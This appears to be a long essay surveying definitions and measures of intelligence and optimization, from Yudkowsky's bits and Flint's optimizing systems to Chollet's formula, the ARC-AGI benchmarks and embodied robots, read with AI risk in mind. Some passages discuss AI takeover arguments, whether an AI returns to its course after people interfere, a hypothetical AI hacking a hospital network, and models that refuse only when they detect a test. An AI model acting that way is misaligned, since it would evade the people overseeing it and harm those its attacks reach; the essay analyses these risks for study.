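Bits measure how rare a result is, not how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, setting the switch correctly takes one bit of optimization, while putting a shuffled pack of cards into one exact order takes about 226.

Bits also don't measure how much better one result is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and concludes that this AI is "not one to fear." One reader considered this a merit of the measure, because the problem leaves little room for improvement. Another gave an example in which half of all plans have at least a 99% chance of success. One bit is enough to find such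 a plan, and the next hundred bits can add at most one percentage point to the chance of success.

The readers' arithmetic is right, but it confirms that a threat model must include the size of the change as well as its rarity. It must also include who is affected, because a plan that is slightly better by the agent's standards can be far worse by everyone else's.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader compared two programs that must each print 10 million bits. One has to print them so that no two neighbouring bits differ, and the other has to produce a music file with a nice-sounding song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so producing one counts as fewer bits, although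 it takes much more ingenuity.

Yudkowsky replied that the repetition task looks easy because people immediately see the short program for it. For a searcher who guesses at random and hears only "right" or "wrong", it is harder. The commenter answered that if the searcher could hear how close each guess was, the repetition task would again be much easier than the other. So a task's difficulty depends on the searcher and the feedback as well as the number of solutions, but the score reflects only the number of solutions.

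A reader of the 2012 post made the same complaint using two tasks from computer science. The first is to find the number that must be added to one given number to get another, which takes a single subtraction. The second is to find values of "true" and "false" that satisfy a long logical formula, and nobody has a fast general method for doing this. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success at each. A pocket calculator that solves the first then scores as many bits as a machine that solves the second, although the second machine would transform much of computing.

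### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization," not as raw bits of optimization. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person who has watched them can do both. "Efficient" means that an agent is more intelligent if it achieves the same result with fewer resources, and Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

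The comments on the original post show why Yudkowsky needed such a correction. One reader, apparently the economist Robin Hanson (the reply addresses a "Robin"), wrote that nothing yet distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is buying the work of its engineers. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain, and that the next day's post would address this.

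The raw score measures something closer to power than to capability, so it is more useful for assessing a deployed system's effects on the world than for testing a new model's skill before release.

A blind search scores higher when it has the resources to make more tries. The best of a million random tries scores about 20 bits, and the best of a trillion about 40. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* objected that a program that tries everything would therefore get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score belongs to the whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If the machine will be destroyed in a year, an exhaustive search that needs a million years will score nothing. This answers the objection, but it also means that a program has no score independent of the machine that runs it.

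Dividing bits of optimization by the number of operations used is a poor way to correct for computing resources. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same number of bits per operation. But a blind searcher making one guess per operation would need about a trillion guesses to reach 40 bits and about a trillion trillion to reach 80. The ratio therefore gives blind search at 40 bits about the same score as a mind that reaches 80 bits with far fewer operations than blind search would need.

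Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving." He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. A partial ordering is enough for the comparison he cared about most, between natural selection and human engineers. Natural selection has produced remarkable organisms, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He was confident that human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

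Hanson had instead proposed a production function, which economists use to relate a system's output to each of its inputs. Yudkowsky objected that this needs common units. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so nobody can simply add up the output of a mind that produces ideas. Market prices provide units, but somebody has to set them, and an economy's own prices can't be used to measure how intelligent the whole economy is. Hanson's approach still has an advantage for AI because it separates skill from resources, which lets researchers ask what the same program would do with ten times the computing power.

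In the same post, Yudkowsky says a definition should not be parochial. A "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon would not have helped the Wright brothers. The definition should also respect creative shortcuts, so that a chess player who removes the opponent's queen by hand counts as finding a solution. He gave up on requiring the definition to yield a practical test, since nobody can calculate exact bits for any real-world problem. The term "cross-domain" also leaves open which domains count and how much weight each should have, choices that Legg and Hutter's formula at least makes explicit.

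### The 2023 search for a better formula

Claude Shannon's theory made information measurable in bits. In the LessWrong post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) and a co-author asked whether optimization could be measured too. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the middle one of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, which seems wrong.

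A measure that takes account of utilities shouldn't change if someone adds 3 to every utility or multiplies them all by 5, because the new numbers describe the same preferences. One attempted fix, measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards, meets this requirement. But adding an imaginary outcome that has no chance of happening can then make the score arbitrarily low, if the outcome is bad enough.

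The follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), turns these requirements into formal conditions. It compares the default distribution p, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing, with the distribution pₐ that results from an action a, given a utility function u. The conditions are:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
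- Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores.

Informally, the measure also had to be "interesting and not weird," which mainly meant offering insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions.

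The six formal conditions leave almost no room for this. Any measure that meets them all is just the expected utility of the action, with the utilities rescaled and shifted so that doing nothing scores zero. For two reference outcomes x₁ and x₂, where the agent prefers x₁, an example is:

score = (expected u under pₐ − expected u under p) ÷ (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

The proof starts from the condition that a random mixture's score is the average of its components' scores, weighted by probability. An action's score is therefore the weighted average of the scores of its possible outcomes. These outcome scores depend only on the preferences, not on the utility numbers used to represent them, because rescaling or shifting the utilities makes no difference. They also rank every gamble in the same order as the original utilities, because higher expected utility always scores higher. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's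 theorem, the outcome scores can then differ from the original utilities only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant.

The multiplier could still depend on p and u in some clever way, so the post presents the result as moderately strong evidence, not proof, that no interesting measure meets all six conditions.

Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the conditions, and a numerical example shows one violation. If three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has expected utility 3 and scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome half the time has expected utility 2, but its average score is half of log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though the agent would prefer the safe action.

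Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the averaging condition instead. His proposal starts from disturbance, a measure of how far an action shifts the probabilities, whatever anyone's goals are. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have been enough for a result at least this good, and any further disturbance counts as wasted motion. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

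score = the smallest D(p ‖ p′) among all p′ with expected utility at least as high as pₐ

For actions that make things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the original level.

Yudkowsky's switch is a useful test of the formula. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 90% scores about 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores about 2.3. Raising it to certainty scores infinity, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives one bit. Comparing the distributions in the opposite direction would also give one bit, so the result still depends heavily on the choice of disturbance. Because the score no longer averages over outcomes, it also can't show how much optimization went into any one of them.

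A commenter questioned the goal of the exercise. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. People want the measure to show both how hard an outcome is to reach and how much the agent gains from it, and no single number will reliably do both.

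*Towards Measures of Optimisation* lists some reasons why its project may be misguided. Utility functions might already be the right concept, or the right concept might need only an ordering of states. Alex Altair, another LessWrong writer, takes the second view. In a comment on the post, he distinguishes optimization, in which a system's state moves up some ordering, from agency, which also requires choices between risky actions. An agent that must choose between a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one needs to know how much better it is. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, makes no such choice and just takes the next step downhill. The post's third reason is that researchers should perhaps start from a definite use for the measure and let this guide the mathematics. That seems right for AI risk, where the uses are fairly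 definite and place conflicting demands on the measure.

### Systems that return to their targets

All these measures compare the actual outcome with other possible outcomes. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead considers how a system responds to disturbances. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way.

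Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)². If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such tampering. The program recovers only from guesses within its basin of attraction, though. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 50 would lead to ever larger numbers.

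A group of people building a house is also an optimizing system, since they will replace a wall that disappears overnight. Billiard balls are not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes but a barrier will stop it. If the system also includes a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can get the ball past the barrier too.

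Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, Flint's doesn't require separating the optimizer from what it optimizes, and it tests for robustness rather than improbability. Daniel Filan's bottle cap puzzle shows why the second difference matters. Under Flint's definition, a capped bottle of water isn't an optimizing system, because a molecule that someone takes out has no tendency to go back. But by a naive count of improbability, if every molecule could as easily have been outside, the cap would score one bit for each molecule it keeps in, or roughly 10²⁵ bits for half a litre.

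Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint thinks the question is mistaken, like asking whether the planet or the star is orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

Flint compares systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of interference a system can withstand, and how much of each. Duality is how clearly an observer can pick out one part that does the optimizing. It is high for a robot that moves a vase and absent in a tree, which will grow a new trunk from its stump although no single part directs the growth. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change gives the system a different target. If a robot carries a ball to the bottom of a hill, reversing one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top, but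 no such change will make a ball roll uphill by itself.

These properties bear more directly on control than bits do. People who want to stop an AI system are, in Flint's terms, a source of interference, and they need to know whether the system will return to its course afterward. A chess program may score many bits against a human opponent and still stop for good when unplugged. Robustness also depends on the kind of interference. Flint's robot can cope with a moved vase, but a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it.

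The definition gives no overall score, however, and applying it still requires some of the earlier choices. Somebody has to decide which kinds of interference count and how to measure sets of configurations before calling the target set "small" compared with the basin. The example of the 1,024 outcomes showed how much can depend on that measure. Flint's category also includes things that aren't dangerous, such as trees, and excludes some AI systems, such as a network that identifies faces in photographs, because they don't push the world towards any target.

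### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare the word "intelligence" with "engine". Rockets, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that does the work of predicting and steering as intelligent.

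Prediction is treated separately from steering because people can score predictions objectively, though the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose an AI estimates an 80% chance that the sky will be blue, and its reward is proportional to the probability it reported for the actual outcome. Reporting 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.8, so training teaches the AI to overstate its confidence. If the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, honest reporting earns the highest average reward, and being certain but wrong brings an infinite penalty. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the AI answers one combined question about colour and rain or two separate ones. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

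Good predictors with the same information will come to agree because they face the same reality, but agents that steer well may aim for entirely different outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter of steering. More data and computing power tend to correct a mistaken prediction, but they don't correct a destination that people dislike. A developer can measure how well a model predicts on any page of text, but can measure how well it steers only relative to a destination, which the tester usually assigns.

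*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, *Reason* magazine's review of the book, objects that this definition combines understanding with acting and so assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. The review describes language models as "prediction without steering."

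One reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is that their definition is functional and only states what they mean by "intelligence". They accept that others use the word differently, and ask readers of the book to think of "artificial prediction and steering" wherever it mentions artificial intelligence. This answers the charge of circularity if they use the word consistently. The book's argument then applies to machines that both predict and steer, and it needs separate evidence that people will build such machines. The review's complaint would be justified if Yudkowsky and Soares treated a system's success at prediction as proof that it steers.

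Their other reply is that very good prediction takes planning. Someone who wants to predict the physical world may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. So a superintelligence built only to predict is not a safe alternative, because it would have to steer to predict so well.

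Reason's review answers that this shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. This is a fair point about how far the steering extends, since a program that chooses its next calculation steers only a very small domain, and the magnet example doesn't show that it must come to steer anything larger. But the point becomes less reassuring as a predictor needs more experiments, and as those experiments take more equipment and money.

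The review's argument about today's systems relies on the claim that the parts of AI agents that set goals, plan and act use traditional, interpretable, hand-written techniques. This is no longer true. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks, and the model itself plans, chooses tools and recovers from its mistakes. Such agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies train for steering directly because customers want it, so it matters less whether prediction must lead to steering.

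The review's best counterexample is the market. Markets predict scarcity through prices and steer resources towards the uses people value most. Nobody designed them as a whole or fully understands them, so they seem to fit the book's definition, and the review credits them with unprecedented prosperity. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the stock market as an example of something that predicts well without resembling a brain. The case shows that something can be good at prediction and steering without causing a catastrophe. But where a market steers resources depends on what people will pay for, and it acts through people, who can pass laws against what it does. Neither has to be true of an AI system that carries out its own plans.

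## Intelligence as learning and development

The measures in the last two sections score what a system achieves. A slow learner loses some reward under Legg and Hutter's formula, but a system that starts with the right answers loses nothing, wherever the answers came from. Developmental accounts treat how a system acquired an ability as part of what makes that ability intelligent. If a child and a program both solve a puzzle, an observer learns little about the intelligence of either without knowing what each had already learned and how.

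### From the child machine to core knowledge

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that engineers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to imitate an adult mind directly. He guessed that the starting program could be simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "lots of blank sheets." Teachers would use rewards and punishments, along with more direct instruction. He expected that a teacher would often have very little idea what was going on inside the pupil.

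The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children build their knowledge by acting on things and revising their expectations when the results surprise them. He described four stages. Until about age two, children know the world through their senses and movements. From then until about seven, they can use words and images to represent absent things, but they tend to judge by appearances. A four-year-old who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one will often say there is now more water. Between about seven and eleven, children reason logically about concrete things, and after that they can also reason about abstract ones. Piaget thought that each stage depends on the one before, so teaching could do little to help a child skip ahead.

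Later experiments found many of these abilities at younger ages. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, studied infants by measuring how long they look at seemingly impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another. She concluded that people are born with a few systems of "core knowledge". In her view, infants expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight, and they expect agents to pursue goals. They also have a rough sense of small numbers and of the geometry of their surroundings. If she is right, the infant mind is less like a blank notebook than Turing suggested.

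The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. A learner can therefore do well only by assuming something about the world that happens to be true.

*The Development of Embodied Cognition: Six Lessons from Babies* (2005), by Linda Smith and Michael Gasser of Indiana University, draws six lessons for engineers from findings about infants: use several senses at once, develop in small steps, have a body, explore, be social and learn a language. A baby who shakes a rattle sees, hears and feels the same event, so each sense can help train the others. By exploring, a baby can also find both a problem and its solution without anyone setting a task. A baby with a ribbon tied from its foot to a hanging mobile kicks at random, discovers that the mobile moves, and kicks more.

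Developers of language models applied these lessons in almost the reverse order. Their systems learned language first, then pictures, and only later learned to act. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* contrasts the speech that children hear, which comes with intonation, gesture and a shared situation, with the text that models are trained on, which adults mostly wrote for other adults. The difference is real, but experiments are needed to determine what it implies about the models' abilities.

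### Imitation and innovation

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children work out causes. In a 2014 study, she, Christopher Lucas and colleagues used a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on top of it. They gave preschoolers and adults evidence that the box needed two particular blocks at once. The preschoolers accepted this unusual rule more readily than the adults, who tended to assume that a single block was enough. Gopnik thinks of childhood as a protected period for exploration, in which children can try unlikely ideas because others provide for them.

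*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares children with language models. It describes the models as cultural technologies, which pass on what people already know, and as powerful engines of imitation. The researchers tested whether the models could also innovate. In one experiment, 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models first chose which objects go together, such as a compass and a ruler, which requires only familiar associations. Then they chose a tool for a job when the usual one was missing. To draw a circle without a compass, they could pick a ruler (which is associated with compasses), a teapot with a round base, or a stove.

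On the first task, children chose correctly 88% of the time and adults 84%, while the models ranged from 59% to 83%. On the second, children chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 95%, while the models ranged from 8% to 75%. The worst model did much worse than guessing, which suggests that the association with the ruler misled it.

However, the best model came within ten percentage points of the children, and results ranged from 8% to 75% among systems that all learned from text. That range is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what models can learn from text, so the paper was right to end its full title with "(Yet)". Repeating the teapot question with a current model would prove little, because models now learn from text that describes the experiment. Unfamiliar games are a better test because players can find the hidden rules only by acting. On one set of these games, ARC-AGI-3,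 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Working out a game's rules differs from inventing a tool, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the makers of these games plan a successor aimed at invention.

### Chollet's formula

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave part of the developmental account a mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts from the complaint that developers can give a system skill at any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and probably could have learned many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because the intelligence involved may belong entirely to its programmers.

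Chollet therefore separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen copy of what the system can do at one task. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system. He considers a system more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less knowledge and experience, on tasks that demand more adaptation.

To make this exact he uses the same idea of complexity as Legg and Hutter. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to write S for someone who already has X. The three quantities are then:

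priors = [H(S) − H(S | the system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

experience = sum over training steps of [H(S | the system so far) − H(S | the system so far and the new data)] ÷ H(S)

generalization difficulty = H(S | the system at the start and the simplest program that handles the training cases) ÷ H(S)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before training. Experience is the useful new information that each training step offered the system. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest answer to the training cases provides.

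Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one classifies −0.1 correctly. Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring simple explanations, but Chollet argues that the simplest summary of past data may discard information needed for future cases.

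Leaving aside the averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Training that doesn't reach the required skill contributes nothing. Vastola's impossibly large book scores about zero because it starts with the whole solution, which leaves no generalization difficulty.

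Like Υ, Chollet's measure cannot be calculated, and it requires someone to choose which tasks count and how much. Chollet makes that choice openly, proposing tasks that matter to humans. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale and argues that human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of cities but bad at finding the longest one. He does not present his definition as the only correct one.

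*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) nevertheless places his work with the realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that can be measured across all systems. This description fits the public leaderboards that grew out of his paper better than the paper itself, in which a score is meaningful only relative to a chosen range of tasks.

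### How ARC holds priors fixed

Since the formula can't be calculated, Chollet designed a test that keeps most of the formula's terms constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the exact answer for a new grid within three tries. In one puzzle a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern.

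Every test-taker sees the same few examples, which holds experience constant. Every puzzle is different, and 200 of them are secret, so neither a program nor its developer can prepare for them individually. The puzzles rely only on the kind of core knowledge Spelke describes: objects, goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry. Chollet excluded words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what they mean. He also avoided generating the puzzles with a single program, since a solver could then succeed by working out how that program operated.

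This design controls priors only if solvers know nothing relevant beyond the list, and Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take the test. Modern language models have far more. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, believes that models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Its best evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. These are the correct ARC codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. Developers could therefore raise their models' scores through training on similar puzzles, which the benchmark was intended to prevent.

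ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Chollet had wanted something like this in 2019, when he called ARC's format too closed and suggested scoring solvers by how much feedback they needed. The new score for a level is roughly:

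(actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, and later levels have more weight. The score counts actions but not computation, so it approximates how much experience a system needs. The official results come from 110 private games designed to differ from the 25 public ones.

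The score still reflects more than learning. The Foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers wrapped it in software they had built around a few public games, but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation takes this as evidence that the model could see the games well enough and lacked only the strategy, which humans had supplied. *DiG-bench* (2026), however, suggests that at least some of the difficulty was visual and spatial. It rewrote the logic of five games as short strings of text, as closely as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although the model had scored 0.4% on the private games when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Memory also affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense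 long histories.

Liew (2026) objects in *Explore Before You Solve* that unintelligent strategies, such as repeating one action up to 200 times, succeed on all 25 public games. The Foundation already refuses to report official scores on the public set, so the objection mainly weakens claims that other people base on that set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more general worry that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else.

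### Two attackers with the same skill

Suppose two AI systems can break into a hospital's computer network equally well, but one learned from ten examples and the other from ten million. Assume the shortest adequate hacking program is 1,000 bits long, each system began with half of it, and each example offers on average 50 useful bits that the learner doesn't yet have. The slow learner absorbs almost nothing from each example, so the information it misses counts again in the next one. Set value and skill to 1 and generalization difficulty to 0.4 for both systems.

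| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Score | 0.4 | 0.0000008 |

By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is about half a million times as intelligent, but the hospital's security staff face the same attack from both. Gaps like this also occur in practice, at least in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand.

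Now the hospital installs a new defence that neither system has seen, and the methods both systems were using fail. If the fast learner again needs about ten attempts, it may be back inside the same afternoon. If the slow learner needs millions, the hospital will notice the flood of failed logins long before one succeeds. Attempts against a live network resemble actions in ARC-AGI-3 because each one carries some risk for the attacker, while thinking between attempts carries none.

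The slow learner can still do harm. If its operators can get a copy of the new defence, it can practise on the copy millions of times without anyone at the hospital knowing. Its ten million examples may also have covered so many kinds of defence that the new one is only a small variation on one it has already seen. Once one copy of the system has learned the new attack, its operators can transfer what it learned to all the others.

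The same system can also be both a slow and a fast learner. A language model needs an enormous amount of text to become competent, but it can then pick up a new task from a few examples or a short period of trial and error. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns each new game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It tries a few actions, writes down which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and consults these notes later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

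Chollet's formula gives such a system little credit, because priors and experience are both in the denominator and the original training counts as one or the other. But the hospital needs to know how quickly the finished system will learn from now on, regardless of how much training it took to build. A more useful test for the hospital would count the attempts the system needs to get through a defence built after the system's training ended. This test keeps Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it, but drops the penalty for prior knowledge.

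The Foundation thinks that current models are still limited by what they know. By its account, they can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Much of hacking meets both conditions, because it has a large published literature and an attempted break-in usually either works or doesn't. So even if the Foundation is right about these limits, they should not reassure the hospital much.

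### What a snapshot can miss

If abilities depend on how a system acquired them, a test result on one day can overstate or understate them. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that scores are often too high. Bar examiners assume that candidates haven't memorized a large part of the internet. A human who passes has probably acquired related skills along the way, but a language model that passes may not have. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. Mitchell recommends the kind of control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that scores can also be too low, since a change of settings tripled one of them.

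The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose two models both refuse to help with a break-in during a test. One may have learned to avoid harming people, and the other to avoid requests that look like tests. Their refusals are identical, and the difference appears only in a situation that neither model met in training. Chollet comes close to this point when he imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible. The child's behaviour has so far been perfectly successful by the standard that shaped it, but it is poor preparation for anything else. However, Chollet's formula leaves values out, and he says he does not try to model why a system should pursue its goal.

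Developers have a record of nearly everything their models learned from, which no parent has, but they still can't work out a model's values from that record. Turing predicted that the teacher of a child machine would be in this position. The developmental account gives developers a good reason to distrust a single test of behaviour, but it helps them much less to predict what a particular course of training will produce.

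The strongest argument against considering development when assessing risk is that harm requires skill, however the system acquired it. The theft of a medical record does the same harm whether the thief learned quickly or slowly. On this view, evaluators should measure what a system can do, not how it learned to do it. Chollet himself accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people care only about that task as specified.

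The reply is that a skill test covers only the tasks in it, and opponents change the task. How much this matters depends on the hazard. If a model can already guide a novice through making a known pathogen, that skill alone is enough to justify safeguards, since nobody will quickly redesign the pathogen to stop it. Computer security is different because defenders constantly install new protections. A system that fails every security test today but learns to get past a new defence in ten attempts may be a greater danger next month than one that passes every test but has stopped learning.

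## Intelligence as a fit between body, strategy and surroundings

How much harm the fast and slow learners in the last section could do depended partly on the hospital's defences. Embodied and ecological accounts of intelligence start from this kind of dependence. On the embodied account, some of what people usually credit to a mind comes from the body and its contact with the world. On the ecological account, nobody can judge a strategy without knowing where an agent will use it. Legg and Hutter average over all surroundings, which hides the particular match between agent and setting that these accounts use to explain success.

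### Robots without a map

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot that moved between rooms and pushed large painted blocks around. A separate computer turned its camera images into a logical description of the rooms, and a planning program used this description to work out a sequence of actions for the robot to carry out. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Rodney Brooks of MIT argues that Shakey worked only because its builders had carefully prepared the rooms. The walls were plain and evenly lit, with dark baseboards that made the edge of the floor easy to find. Twenty years later, no robot working in an ordinary office had matched everything Shakey did in its prepared rooms. Robots of this type could also take one to five minutes or more to sense, plan and act once, which is far too slow when people are walking about.

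From about 1984, Brooks built robots with no central map or planner. He stacked layers of simple circuits. Each layer connected sensors to motors and produced some behaviour by itself. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer used sonar to keep away from walls and moving people. A higher layer set a destination and drove the robot straight towards it. This layer needed no information about obstacles because the lowest layer steered around them. Sometimes one action changed the robot's surroundings in a way that triggered the next, so the robot completed a sequence that was not stored anywhere. The idea is best known by the title of Brooks's paper *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He thought complete internal models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

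In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the philosopher David Kirsh (1991) agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts can go only so far. Progress in AI since then supports him. The most capable systems now prove theorems and write large programs, and no sensor can detect most of what matters in such work. Part of Brooks's advice still applies, though. A coding agent that is unsure what a program will do usually runs it and reads the error message, which takes less work and is more reliable than predicting the result.

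### Legs that do a controller's work

The walking machine described in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) shows how a body can replace computation. It has stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip, but no motor or controller. Someone starts it by hand at the top of a gentle ramp. One leg rolls forward over its curved foot while the other swings like a pendulum and lands in time to take the weight. The descent replaces the energy lost at each landing. On a 2.5% slope, the machine settled into a steady walk of 0.46 metres per second.

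The gait also corrects itself. McGeer calculated that a disturbance to the machine's speed on that slope shrinks to about 70% of its previous size with each step, so less than 3% remains after ten steps. Flint looks for this kind of return to a target in an optimizing system, but here it comes entirely from the shape and weight of the legs.

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) replaced the slope with small motors and compared the result with people and with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. They divided the energy each walker used by its weight and the distance it covered. The robot they built at Cornell weighed 13 kilograms, walked at 0.4 metres per second and used 11 watts:

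11 ÷ (13 × 9.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.2

The Cornell robot and people both use about 0.2 units of energy per unit of weight and distance. The researchers estimated 3.2 for Asimo, so the Cornell robot used about a sixteenth of the energy for its weight. It also walked more naturally. Asimo constantly controls the angle of every joint, while the Cornell robot's sensors detected only contact with the ground and its controller only switched the motors on and off once per step.

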